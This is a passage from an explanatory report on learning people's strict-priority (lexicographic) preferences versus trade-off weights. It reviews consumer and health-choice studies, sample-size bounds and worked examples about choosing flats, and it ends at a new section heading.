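Chambers and colleagues' theory of learning preferences from finite data also doesn't cover strict priority over a continuous attribute. They assume preferences are continuous, so a clear preference survives a small enough change to either alternative. A tenant who puts safety first prefers a quiet flat to an equally safe noisy one, but would choose the noisy one if the quiet one were even slightly less safe.

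### Why ordinary choice data are often not enough

A learner with only a record of past choices may not have the comparisons it needs to tell strict priority from trade-offs. The tenant with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 2 departs from strict priority on one pair in 120, so a random sample of 20 different pairs has a one-in-six chance of including it. If 20% of answers are wrong, a full set of 120 answers will contain about 24 mistakes, and the one real trade-off will not stand out from them.

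Kohli and Jedidi used simulated customers to measure how much data it takes to tell strict priority from trade-offs. For each customer, they first compared how well the answers were fitted by trade-off weights and by the most flexible variant of strict priority, which can rank individual values and treat some of them as equal. If the weights fitted significantly better, they classified the customer as making trade-offs. Otherwise they chose a simpler form of strict priority, if one fitted about as well.

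For customers who did make trade-offs, with eight attributes and 20% of comparisons reversed, the results were as follows.

| Products ranked | Comparisons | Correctly identified as making trade-offs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 276 | 35% |
| 32 | 496 | 65% |
| 48 | 1,128 | 90% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 100% |

With 24 products, the program was wrong in 13 of 20 runs. It inferred an ordinary strict order in nine of these and one of the variants in the other four. In the same setting, it never mistook a customer with any form of strict priority for one who made trade-offs.

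The program's errors all went in one direction because it defaulted to strict priority unless the data showed otherwise. This is reasonable when there are plenty of data, since weights can reproduce any strict order, and strict priority is the simpler rule when both fit equally well. But with few data and many reversed comparisons, a tie may mean there is too little evidence to distinguish the rules. With 24 products, the weights and the most flexible variant each matched 74% of the comparisons on average. When only 5% of comparisons were reversed, the weights matched 90% and the variant 85%, and the program identified trade-offs in 85% of runs.

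When the program finds a strict order from so little data, this is therefore weak evidence that the customer has one. Suppose half of all customers have an ordinary strict order and half make trade-offs. At the rates for 24 products, 69% of the customers whom the program classifies as having an ordinary strict order really have one. If only one customer in five has a strict order, this falls to 36%.

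Extra data helps more when it is used to fit the rules than when it is used only to test them. Kohli and Jedidi found that fitting the rules to 24 products and testing them on another 24 raised the success rate from 35% to 50%, whereas using all 48 for both raised it to 90%. Comparing the rules only on the pairs where their predictions differ would probably also help, since both rules do equally well on the other pairs.

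Testing for strict priority takes far fewer answers when the questions are designed for it. With eight yes/no attributes and a proposed order, the direct test has seven questions. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, the errors are independent, and each question is repeated until one answer has been given three more times than the other. The test then takes about 34 answers in total, and a person with strict priorities passes about 90% of the time. The comparison with the simulation is not entirely fair, because the simulated attributes had up to four values and the program also had to find the order.

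Giesen, Laue and Nimczick, in *Measuring a Lexicographic Bias in Linear Conjoint Analysis Models*, measure how close a person's weights come to a strict order instead of giving a yes/no verdict. They rank every alternative by the fitted weights and count how many places in total the alternatives would have to move to match a strict ranking. For the order safe, quiet, near, cheap, the total is 2 places with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 2, and 20 places with weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3.

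Giesen and colleagues judge whether a total is small by comparing it with the totals for 4,000 sets of random weights. In a study of which computer-generated images people liked better, fewer than 0.1% of the random sets came as close to a strict order as the fitted weights did. Such a measure still depends on the range of values. For the tenant who counts safety as 10 and every €10 of rent as 1, the total is zero when rents differ by at most €50, but not when they differ by up to €200.

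## How often people judge by strict priority

Few people follow a plain priority order exactly, but many come close. In a study of 69 students who judged laptops, a plain order described 14 of them well enough, looser versions described another 32, and describing the remaining 23 required trade-off weights. Such figures depend on how the researchers asked their questions and what they compared strict priority with.

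### Sixty-nine students and sixteen laptops

In spring 2001, Kohli and Jedidi asked 69 MBA students at an American university to rate 16 imaginary laptops, each described on a card, from 1 to 100. The laptops differed in price ($1,999, $2,599 or $2,895), memory (32, 64 or 96 MB), brand (Dell, Compaq or none), processor speed (266 or 300 MHz) and hard drive (3 or 4 GB). Each student's ratings gave up to 120 comparisons between pairs of laptops.

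Kohli and Jedidi fitted trade-off weights and the four forms of strict priority from their simulations to each student's ratings. The most useful form lets some values of an attribute count as equal. One student, for example, rated every 300 MHz laptop above every 266 MHz one and, within each speed, preferred more memory. Among the fast laptops with 64 MB, this student rated two Compaqs above a Dell, but among the slow ones with 96 MB, a Dell came above a Compaq. If brand comes third, an order that ranks Dell and Compaq separately cannot produce both results. But the higher-rated laptops were cheaper in both cases. The order fits all 16 ratings if Dell and Compaq count as equal, both better than no brand, and price comes next.

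Another student's judgements fitted the variant that ranks individual values. This student put Dell above everything else, then looked at price, and then preferred Compaq to no brand.

The table gives the results as Kendall's tau, measured here over pairs of laptops. A tau of 0.75 means the rule put about 87.5% of pairs in the same order as the student did, and 0.90 means about 95%. Kohli and Jedidi used the same series of tests as in their simulations to assign each student a rule.

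| Rule | Average tau, all 69 students | Students assigned to the rule | Average tau, those students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard priority order | 0.75 | 14 | 0.80 |
| Some values count as equal | 0.84 | 28 | 0.88 |
| Individual values ranked | 0.78 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Both changes | 0.86 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Trade-off weights | 0.90 | 23 | 0.94 |

Of the 28 students who treated some values as equal, 22 made no distinction between Dell and Compaq, and 17 made none between 64 and 96 MB. Allowing ties between values adds nothing for yes/no attributes, because treating both values as equal would remove the attribute altogether. But yes/no attributes often merge finer values already. For example, "near" can cover both a ten-minute and a fifteen-minute walk. If the cards had said only whether a laptop was branded and had enough memory, more students might have fitted a standard order. The learner would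 have to choose the same cut-offs as the student, though, and these varied: 13 of the 28 treated the two lower prices as equal, while nine treated the two higher ones as equal.

The tests favour strict priority, as they did in the simulations. For the 14 students with a standard order, weights matched an average of three or four more pairs out of 120 than a strict order did. A strict order describes these students' ratings fairly well, but the students may still make trade-offs.

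Kohli and Jedidi also tested the rules by removing one laptop at a time, refitting to the other 15, and predicting how the missing laptop would compare with each of them. For the 46 students with some form of strict priority, the average tau was 0.78 for the assigned rule and 0.77 for weights, so the more restrictive rule predicted just as well. The check is weaker than it looks, because Kohli and Jedidi had used all 16 laptops to choose each student's rule, and weights had already shown no clear advantage for these 46 students.

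The students also disagreed about what came first. Among the 42 who had a standard order or treated some values as equal, half put brand first, 24% price, 17% memory and 9% speed. They had 25 different orders, and only five students shared the most common one, so a learner that assumed everyone had the same order would be wrong about most of them.

### Smartphones, computers and cameras

In *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007) asked 339 students to judge 32 smartphones described by seven attributes, such as price, size and brand. About half ranked all 32 phones. The others first picked the phones they would seriously consider, six or seven on average, and ranked only those. Everyone then took a short IQ test to clear their memory and ranked two new sets of four phones on a different kind of screen. Yee and colleagues tested their predictions against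 these last rankings.

The strict rule in this study ranked individual values, each of which could be a reason to accept a phone or to reject it. It was compared mainly with a trade-off rule in which no weight could be more than four times any other. The strict rule predicted the new rankings better for 56% of students and worse for 43%. Kohli and Jedidi cite this study as showing that about two thirds of people use strict rules, which is more than Yee and colleagues report.

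The limit on the weights accounts for much of the strict rule's success. The tenant with weights of 10, 6, 3 and 2 makes trade-offs but breaks the limit, because 10 is five times 2. A student for whom the strict rule does better may therefore also be making trade-offs, but care much more about some things than others. Without the limit, weights ordered 74.3% of the new pairs correctly, compared with 74.5% for the strict rule. A strict order of whole attributes, which is what a halving search finds, ordered only 65.8% correctly, though it did better than the ranking of individual values for about a third of the students.

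Yee and colleagues also reanalysed older data in which 201 people rated 16 computers described by 13 yes/no attributes. These data match the flat example most closely, because ranking the values of yes/no attributes is the same as ranking the attributes and choosing which answer is better for each. The strict order predicted 79.0% of new pairs correctly, compared with 82.7% for unrestricted weights and 66.4% for weights within the fourfold limit. The strict order and the unrestricted weights were almost equally accurate at naming a person's favourite among four new computers, at 68.6% and 69.2%. The trade-offs that the strict order misses seem to matter more for ranking the other computers than for finding the best one.

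A later online study, *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, fitted strict priorities with the same kind of algorithm and compared them with standard trade-off weights. The strict priorities were less accurate overall at predicting judgements left out of the fitting.

Psychologists have looked for strict priorities in factual judgements as well as in tastes. In experiments published in 2000, Bröder tested whether people use take-the-best to choose between two options described by four yes/no clues. As Yee and colleagues report, he compared weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, which act like a strict order, with equal weights and with unrestricted ones. In one experiment with 40 participants, the strict weights described 28% of them and equal weights described nobody. The method could not classify the other 72%, so we can't count them as making trade-offs.

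Many people may be strict about only one or two attributes. Yee and colleagues cite an analysis of camera choices by Gilbride and Allenby (2004), who estimated that 58% of respondents rejected cameras based on one attribute, 33% based on two and 2% based on three, while 8% made trade-offs throughout. A person who rejects every camera above a certain price may still weigh the remaining attributes against each other, so these figures do not show that 92% have a complete priority order. The smartphone results are consistent with this, since a price of $499 was among the first three values in the order for 49% of students, usually as a reason to reject the phone.

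### Choosing, matching and rating

People appear to follow strict priorities more when they choose between two options than when they state how much of one thing would make up for another. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012; first published in 1988) compared these two tasks using questions about public policies, job applicants and benefit plans. Each option had two attributes. In the second task, called *matching*, the researcher leaves one value blank, and the person fills in whatever would make the two options equally good. People chose the option that was better on the more important attribute more often than matching answers implied, a pattern psychologists call the *prominence effect*.

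Suppose a tenant says that an unsafe flat for €900 a month is as good as a safe one for €1,000, but takes the safe one when the learner offers both. If many tenants do this, chance alone doesn't explain it. They give safety more weight when choosing between flats than when judging which flats are equally good.

*Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options, or said how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or priced them. Ratings fell in between. Since Kohli and Jedidi's students gave ratings, they might have looked stricter if they had chosen between pairs of laptops. In the online study mentioned above, the strict rule likewise predicted rankings better than it predicted ratings.

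*The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with 1,217 Swedish adults. Participants imagined working in health care and comparing two cancer treatments. One cost a million kronor per patient, and 1% of patients died during treatment. Nobody died from the other, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. After some unrelated questions, they chose between the two treatments, with the safer one priced at their own figure. Ninety per cent chose the safer treatment, as did 94% in a second scenario where the risk was a 2% chance of paralysis.

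Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with specialists in setting health-care priorities, most of whom had worked in the field as researchers, clinicians or policymakers. The specialists chose the safer treatment 81% and 86% of the time. Professional experience of such decisions may weaken the effect but clearly does not remove it.

These percentages are not the share of people who give health strict priority over money. Someone who did could not answer the matching question, because no cost would be high enough to make the treatments equal. The analysis also excluded participants whose figure for the safer treatment was no higher than the cost of the riskier one, which left 660 of the 1,217 for the cancer scenario. Some of those excluded may have misunderstood the question, and some may have refused to put a price on a life.

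The remaining participants had stated a trade-off, and their later choices show only that they used health to break ties. A person who weighs attributes against each other, and uses the most important one to decide between equally good options, would choose the same way. To test whether health outweighs any cost, the researchers would have had to raise the price well above the figure each participant gave and ask again.

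Persson and colleagues suggest that people want to be able to justify their choices, and that saving a patient is easier to defend than saving money. They regard the effect as a bias, because the money could help other patients. But a tenant might reasonably trust their choice more than the €900 figure, which they may have given without much thought. To predict choices, a learner should ask for choices. If the aim is to advise someone on how to spend a budget, it is worth also asking the matching question and showing the person where the two answers conflict.

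### What people say about their own priorities

Asking for a person's priority order is the quickest way to get it, but a stated order does not show whether the person makes trade-offs. A tenant who gives four priorities weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would state the same order as one who gives them weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3, but only the first tenant always chooses by that order.

"Importance" is also ambiguous. A tenant who ranks rent first may mean that rent would decide between any two flats, or only that rents in this city differ a lot. In the laptop study, two measures of importance differed even though both came from ratings rather than direct questions. Kohli and Jedidi ranked each student's attributes by how much they counted under the fitted trade-off weights, and compared this ranking with the strict order found by the greedy method. The average tau between the two orders was 0.65. For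 one student it was as low as −0.40, which means that the two orders disagreed on most pairs of attributes.

Direct questions also may not reveal priorities that show up in choices. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) asked people how many men a hypothetical medical project would have to save to be as attractive as one that saves 100 women. In two studies, between 88% and 95% of participants gave answers that valued men and women equally. When the same people later had to choose between the two projects, over 80% chose the one that saved women.

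A strict order could produce this apparent contradiction. Suppose a person puts the number of lives first and prefers to save women when the numbers are equal. No number of men makes the two projects exactly equal, because 100 is too few and 101 is too many. The person will probably write 100 and then choose the women. So a matching question can hide a low-ranked priority, and to find it the learner has to ask for a choice between options that are equal in everything more important.

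Some of the other results suggest that people trade lives against other considerations. Participants tended to help children over adults and existing patients over future ones, even when the project they chose saved fewer people and they had described the two projects as equally attractive. If they had put the number of lives strictly first, they would have chosen the project that saved more people.

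People sometimes go further and call a value non-negotiable, which, taken literally, is a claim of strict priority. Persson and colleagues describe health as sometimes a *sacred value*, one that many people are reluctant to trade however large the benefit. Some marketing surveys invite similar claims by asking which features a buyer would never accept, but Yee and colleagues note that respondents often find this difficult. As Dzyabura and Hauser warned, people don't always keep to such rules. A learner should therefore test such a claim with a choice before relying on it. If a tenant says that safety is non-negotiable, the learner can check whether they still pick 1000, which offers only safety, over 0111, which offers everything else.

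Even that test is weaker for judgements about life and health than for judgements about flats. A tenant can imagine living in either flat and may soon have to choose one. Participants in a survey about cancer treatments see no patients and face no consequences for their answers, so they lose nothing by refusing a trade-off.

### A real priority or a shortcut

Some people answer every question in a survey by choosing the option that is best on one attribute, as many of the travellers surveyed by Killi and colleagues did. If the range of values was too narrow to make them switch, their answers are weak evidence of whether they judge by strict priority. Otherwise, they may put that attribute first, or they may be looking at only one attribute to get through a tiring task.

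According to *Randomized Algorithms*, people are likely to use a shortcut when there are many options and they lack the time, information or ability to compare them all properly. The smartphone experiment offers some support for this. Ranking all 32 phones took students nearly nine minutes, compared with under four for the shorter task, and they enjoyed it less. The strict rule predicted better than the limited weights for 62% of the students who did the full ranking and for 50% of those who did the shorter task. However, the tasks differed in more than effort, because the full ranking also gave the program 496 ordered pairs per student, compared with an average of 183 from the shorter task.

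Two other results from the same experiment don't fit the shortcut explanation. Yee and colleagues gave another 86 students a shorter task with 16 phones instead of 32, and the strict rule did no worse against the weights than it had in the longer task. Letting some students sort the phones by attribute, which should make it easier to judge one attribute at a time, also made no significant difference. Yee and colleagues suggest that even 16 phones may be enough to make people simplify.

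Evidence also suggests that people avoid trade-offs for reasons other than effort. Kohli and Jedidi cite Drolet and Luce (2004), who found that consumers use strict priorities when they have emotional reasons not to make a trade-off. For example, a parent may refuse to consider what cut in rent would make up for an unsafe street, even with plenty of time to think about it. In the Swedish health study, tiredness is unlikely to explain participants' choices because they made only two choices between treatments. But many had already named a price for safety, so a firm priority doesn't explain their choices either. They may have chosen the treatment that was easier to defend.

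The order of the questions could help separate these explanations. Someone who gets tired should make fewer trade-offs as a survey goes on, while someone with a real priority should refuse them from the first question. The learner could therefore ask the test questions at the start and repeat them at the end. If a tenant picks 0111 over 1000 at the start but always picks the safe flat by the end, the early answer is the better guide to how they would choose a home. If the tenant picks 1000 both times, the learner can ask at what rent they would accept the unsafe flat, and then offer it for a little less.

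## Fitting an order to a person who makes trade-offs

When a learner fits a priority order to someone who makes trade-offs, more answers remove some of its wrong predictions but not all of them. With four yes/no attributes, the error that remains is small, because the best order gets at most 10 of the 120 pairs of flats wrong. This error grows with the number of attributes. It also does more harm than the share of wrong predictions suggests when the learner uses the order to pick one option from a long list.

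### The error floor

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error of a learned model into two parts. For priority orders, the split is

prediction error = error floor + estimation error.

The *error floor* is the prediction error of the best possible order. The *estimation error* is how far the learned order's prediction error exceeds that floor. Extra answers reduce only the estimation error.

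For flats, we can find the floor by counting.

| Weights for safe, quiet, near, cheap | Pairs the best order gets wrong | Error floor |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 6, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 10, 8, 5, 1 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 7, 6, 5, 3 | 10 | 8.3% |

In the third row, all four mistakes are in comparisons between a safe flat and one that is both quiet and near. Safe has a weight of 10, quiet and near together have 13, and cheap has too little weight to change the result. The last row is the worst case for four attributes, provided no two flats tie. Only ten pairs compare a heavier attribute with lighter ones that could outweigh it, and with these weights the lighter ones outweigh it in all ten.

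In every row, the best order ranks the attributes by weight. Swapping two neighbouring attributes in any order changes the prediction only for pairs of flats that tie on every higher-ranked attribute and are each better on one of the two swapped. Across all such pairs, the lower-ranked attributes favour each flat equally often, so the person chooses the flat that is better on the heavier attribute at least half the time. Moving the heavier attribute above the lighter one therefore never adds mistakes, and repeating such swaps eventually ranks all the attributes by weight.

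The floor rises when many attributes matter about equally. Suppose two flats differ on three attributes, all with the same weight, and each attribute is equally likely to favour either flat. The person takes the flat with more advantages. A priority order follows whichever of the three it ranks highest, and it is wrong when the other two both favour the other flat, which happens a quarter of the time. If n attributes differ and n is odd, so that the flats cannot tie, the error is

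1/2 − C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This gives 25% for three attributes, 31% for five and 38% for eleven. With 101 attributes it is 46%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Every order does equally badly here, so the learner gains nothing by looking for a better one.

The floor also depends on which pairs come up. Suppose the person with weights of 10, 8, 5 and 1 is choosing in a market where every safe flat is noisy and far from work, and every unsafe flat is quiet and near. The market has only four kinds of flat: 1000, 1001, 0110 and 0111. This person prefers both unsafe kinds to both safe ones. An order with quiet at the top gets all six pairs right, so the floor is zero, while any order with safe at the top gets four of the six wrong. In a city with a different mix of flats, the best order for the same person could start with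 safe.

### Getting close to the best order

When the person had strict priorities, about 500 random comparisons were enough for ten attributes with unknown directions. The learner could discard an order after one wrong prediction. If no order fits the person's choices, even the best order makes wrong predictions, so the learner has to estimate each order's error rate and choose the order with the lowest.

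Suppose the estimate for every order is within e/2 of its true error. The order that looks best can then be at most e worse than the one that is best, since the first may look e/2 better than it is and the second e/2 worse. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray. For one order and m comparisons, the estimate is off by more than e/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−me²/2). Multiplying this by the number of orders, N, and keeping the result below d gives the bound in *Understanding Machine Learning*:

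m ≥ 2 ln(2N/d) / e².

With ten attributes, unknown directions and both allowances at 5%, the bound is about 20,600 comparisons, 41 times as many as when some order fits. Most of the increase comes from squaring e, which means dividing by 0.0025 instead of 0.05. With that many comparisons, the learner gets an order whose error is within five percentage points of the floor, however high the floor is. Coming within 2.5 points raises the bound to about 82,000. If the learner knows the directions, the bound for five points falls to about 15,000.

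These figures cover every possible person and every source of pairs, so an actual learner will often need far fewer judgements. For example, suppose the learner only has to decide whether safe or quiet comes first for the person with weights of 10, 8, 5 and 1. The two orders disagree on 16 of the 120 pairs, and the person sides with "safe first" on 12 of those. After nine judgements on pairs where the orders disagree, there is a 95% probability that the majority favours "safe first", the better order. Collecting those nine takes about 68 random comparisons on average.

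The number of attributes matters less than the permitted error. Schmitt and Martignon show that even when no order fits, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of attributes. Finding the order with the fewest mistakes is NP-complete, but in practice simple methods usually come close. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) compared an exact search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the better candidates. The genetic algorithm came very close to the exact optimum and predicted new preferences better than a greedy method.

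The greedy method also does well on real data. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested it on 63 data sets where the task was to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. In nearly every case, it fit as well as the best order they could find, or almost as well. They also quote an earlier result for the German cities task, where the best order got 75.8% of comparisons right, the greedy order 75.6%, take-the-best 74.2% and a random order 70.0%. On that task, replacing the greedy order with the best one would add only 0.2 percentage points, much less than the gain from a model that could get the remaining 24% right.

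### A search that ends with the wrong order

A learner who chooses the questions may do worse than one who gets random pairs. The halving search assumes that the top attribute decides each answer, so it can produce the wrong order when a few lighter attributes win together. This can happen with the person whose weights are 10, 8, 5 and 1, because the second and third attributes add up to 13 and outweigh the first.

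| Flats shown | Total weights | Person picks | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 or 0110 | 11 and 13 | 0110 | Quiet or near comes first |
| 0100 or 0010 | 8 and 5 | 0100 | Quiet comes first |
| 1100 or 0111 | 18 and 14 | 1100 | Safe comes second |
| 1110 or 1101 | 23 and 19 | 1110 | Near comes third, cheap last |

The search returns the order quiet, safe, near, cheap. It fits all four answers, but it gets 12 of the 120 pairs wrong, three times as many as the best order. The person made no mistakes, so repeating the questions would produce the same answers and the same wrong order.

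A different first question would have led to the best order. Booth and colleagues suggest starting with the equivalent of 1100 against 0011. Safe and quiet are then on the same side, the person picks 1100, and the answer to the next question shows that safe outweighs quiet. Starting with 1010 against 0101 also works. There are three ways to split four attributes into two pairs, so a learner who picks one at random has a one-in-three chance of getting the wrong order for this person. For a person with strict priorities, the choice of split would not affect the result.

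With flatter weights, the search can go wrong more than once. The person with weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3 also picks 0110 over 1001, because its weights total 11 rather than 10, and then picks quiet over near. The learner then compares safe with near and cheap together, and safe loses again, by 7 to 8. The learned order is quiet, near, safe, cheap, which puts this person's heaviest attribute third and gets 18 pairs wrong instead of 10.

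One more question, the first in the earlier test of a proposed order, reveals the mistake in the first search. If quiet had strict priority, the person would take 0100 over 1011, but this person takes 1011, by 16 to 8. No priority order fits all five answers. A direct choice between 1000 and 0100 then shows that safe outweighs quiet.

The learner could also avoid the problem by sorting, because a question such as 1000 against 0100 compares only two weights. Correct answers therefore reveal the order of the weights, which is also the best order when all pairs are equally likely. But these answers always fit an order perfectly, so sorting alone can't show that the person makes trade-offs.

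Whichever method the learner uses, a perfect record on its own questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on other pairs. In the failed search, the learned order gets 100% of the learner's questions right but 90% of all pairs. To measure the error, the learner needs a separate set of comparisons, drawn from the market where it will use the order.

### Choosing from a long list

Prediction error counts every wrong answer equally, but some mistakes are much worse for the person than others. After the failed search, the learner predicts that the person will take 0101, worth 9, over 1000, worth 10. The person would lose little by following this prediction as advice. But the same order also ranks 0100 above 1011, and following that would give the person a flat worth 8 instead of one worth 16.

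The loss is larger when the list of options is long. Suppose each option has three finely graded attributes, whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The person weights them equally, so an option's worth is the average of its three values. A learner with a strict order takes the option that scores highest on the top attribute. It almost never reaches the second attribute, because exact ties are so rare.

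The order is wrong about 30% of the time when there are two options. With a hundred options, the highest value on the top attribute is about 0.99 on average. The other two attributes played no part in the choice and average 0.5, so the chosen option is worth

(0.99 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.66.

A random option is worth 0.50 and the best of the hundred about 0.88. The learner therefore gets less than half of the possible improvement over picking at random. On average, about 22 of the 99 options it turned down would have suited the person better.

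| Options on the list | Worth of the learner's choice | Worth of the best option | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The order gets 30% of pairs wrong in every row, but the shortfall grows because a longer list is more likely to include an option that is good on everything, and the learner has no way to recognise it. As the list gets longer, the worth of the best option approaches 1. The learner's choice can never be worth more than two thirds on average, because only one of the three values can improve, so the shortfall approaches one third.

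A test with only a few options can therefore make a strict order look better than it would be in a large catalogue. In the computer study that Yee and colleagues reanalysed, a strict order correctly predicted people's favourite of four computers almost as often as unrestricted weights did. We can't infer from this how the two would compare on a website with hundreds of computers, where a small advantage on the top attribute could decide the recommendation.

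Coarser attributes reduce the damage, because ignoring small differences on the top attribute lets the learner use the other two. Suppose the learner in the example with a hundred options counts each attribute as either good or bad, with the cut-off at 0.5. About twelve of the options will be good on all three attributes, and the strict order picks one of these. That option is worth 0.75 on average, instead of 0.66. If only the top third of values counts as good, the average rises to about 0.83, not far below the 0.88 of the best option. For the same reason, "safe" as a yes/no attribute does less harm to someone who makes trade-offs than a safety score with two decimal places.

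The example assumes that the attributes are unrelated. The shortfall is larger if safer flats are also more expensive, because the safest flat on the list then tends to be one of the worst on price. It is smaller if flats that are good on one attribute tend to be good on the others.

### Simulated customers who make trade-offs

Kohli and Jedidi's simulation gives a rough idea of the floor for more varied weights. They drew the weights at random for customers who made trade-offs. The table shows how many of these customers' comparisons each model matched.

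| Attributes | Products | Strict order, 5% reversed | Weights, 5% reversed | Strict order, 20% reversed | Weights, 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 82% | 89% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 | 32 | 80% | 91% | 70% | 75% |
| 8 | 24 | 82% | 90% | 72% | 74% |
| 8 | 32 | 83% | 92% | 71% | 76% |

A strict order matched 7 to 11 percentage points fewer comparisons than weights did at the lower error rate, but only 2 to 5 points fewer at the higher one. The order did not get any better as the answers got worse. Random reversals hide the difference because they hurt a good model more than a poor one. If a model is wrong about a share f of the customer's real preferences, and the program reverses a share p of the answers independently, the model matches

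(1 − f)(1 − p) + f × p

of the answers. The last term counts the cases in which a wrong prediction happens to match a reversed answer.

We can use this formula to estimate f. With p at 5%, matching 80% to 83% of the answers means that the strict order got about 13% to 17% of the customer's real preferences wrong. With p at 20%, matching 70% to 72% gives the same range, so a learner who looked only at the narrow gap in the noisy data would underestimate the harm.

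This is a rough estimate, because Kohli and Jedidi measured the match on the same answers they used to fit the models. Fitting can pick up some of the reversals, so a model looks better than it would on new comparisons. Even so, 13% to 17% is well below the 25% to 31% for three to five equally weighted attributes. Random weights are uneven, and the more uneven they are, the more often the heaviest attribute decides.

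The more flexible forms of strict priority closed only a small part of the gap. At the lower error rate, the most flexible form matched 83% to 85% of the answers. A plain order mispredicts these customers mostly because they let several small advantages add up, which none of the strict forms allows.

### When a wrong but simple model predicts well

The usual defence of simple orders is that a learner rarely has enough data to do better. Weights can describe the person more accurately, but a learner with few answers may estimate them so poorly that a strict order predicts just as well. Psychologists who study take-the-best call this a *less-is-more effect*.

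A formula in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) shows how long such an advantage can last. The paper is about regression, where a learner estimates numerical weights from noisy observations and can start from a guess, in this case one supplied by a language model. Suppose a guess about one weight is off by δ and the learner never revises it. Its squared error stays at δ². An estimate from n observations alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The fixed guess is therefore better until n reaches

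σ² / δ².

If the guess is off by a fifth of σ, it is more accurate for up to 25 observations, and if it is off by a tenth, for up to 100. Similarly, assuming strict priority leaves the learner less to estimate but introduces a permanent error. The smaller that error is, the more judgements the learner can collect before the assumption stops helping.

The paper's full formula covers a learner who treats the guess as a starting point and allows a variance of τ² around it. The crossover then moves to σ²/(δ² − 2τ²), and there is no crossover when δ² is at most 2τ². For example, if the guess is off by a fifth of σ, setting τ to a tenth of σ doubles the crossover from 25 observations to 50. If τ is 15% of σ, the guess never does worse than starting from nothing.

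Experiments on factual judgements show the same pattern. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed a data set on house prices and found that take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a version of take-the-best that allows for uncertainty about the order. This version beat logistic regression, a standard way to fit weights to yes/no outcomes, on three of four data sets. On the fourth, which had far more cases, regression won at every training size except the smallest.

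Şimşek and Buckmann's comparison is the broadest. For each of their 63 data sets, they trained each method on half of the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half.

| Method | Average share of new comparisons right |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted by logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Decision trees | 74.6% |
| Strict order, greedy or take-the-best | 74.3% |
| Best single attribute | 73.4% |
| Equal weights | 72.5% |

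Fitted weights were more accurate than a strict order by less than half a percentage point. Şimşek and Buckmann explain part of this by how few examples a learner needs to rank two attributes. A few examples are enough to show which attribute is right more often when the difference is large, and when the difference is small, the order hardly matters. After three informative examples, a learner choosing between two attributes reaches at least 91% of the accuracy it would have with the correct ranking.

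But the same table weakens the case for strict orders in particular. The best single attribute did almost as well as a full order, so most of the order's success came from its top rank. And when Şimşek and Buckmann trained the methods on very few comparisons, weighting all attributes equally usually did best. This rule, called *tallying*, counts how many attributes favour each option. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses it as one of three standard theories of how people choose, alongside take-the-best and a weighted sum. Tallying is as simple as a strict order but gives no attribute priority. A shortage of data therefore supports using some simple rule, but doesn't by itself favour a priority order.

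Parpart and colleagues go further and argue that ignoring information is never the best choice. They prove that take-the-best and tallying are both limiting cases of a learner who holds a prior assumption so firmly that the data cannot weaken it. Learners who hold the assumption less firmly fall between each rule and ordinary regression. In tests of the range from tallying to regression, an intermediate learner did best on all 20 data sets, whatever the number of training cases. They conclude that simple rules do well when their assumptions roughly match the world, and that a learner does better still by letting the data adjust those assumptions.

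*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) defends simple rules on the grounds that a person making a judgement without knowing how reliable each clue is has good reason to stop after the few best ones. This makes sense for guessing which of two cities is larger, where the clues are only a means to the right answer. It does not carry over directly to a learner modelling a tenant. If the tenant cares about living near work, a model that leaves this out is wrong about the tenant, even if it predicts well.

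Preferences also differ from the factual tasks in how fully the attributes determine the answer. In the 63 data sets, even the best method got a quarter of new comparisons wrong, so the attributes often did not settle the answer and a better rule could gain little. If a tenant weighs four attributes consistently, those attributes determine every choice. The 201 people who rated computers fall in between. For them, unrestricted weights beat a strict order by almost four percentage points, a larger gap than in the factual tasks.

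In learning theory, strict orders have a smaller advantage over trade-off rules than their simplicity suggests. When the directions are unknown, the two have the same VC dimension, so the worst-case number of comparisons grows at the same rate for both. For flats with known directions, there are 24 possible priority orders, and weights can produce 336 different rankings. If the person answers correctly, 177 random comparisons are enough to choose among all 336 with the usual 95% confidence that the error is at most 5%. For the person with weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3, a strict order would have an error of at least 8.3%, however many comparisons were used.

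A learner who can ask questions does not need the defence. With four attributes, sorting them and then testing the order takes at most seven questions, because sorting always includes a direct comparison of the last two. If the person answers consistently, the learner then knows whether a strict order is enough for this person or weights are needed.

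## Fitting trade-off weights to a person with strict priorities

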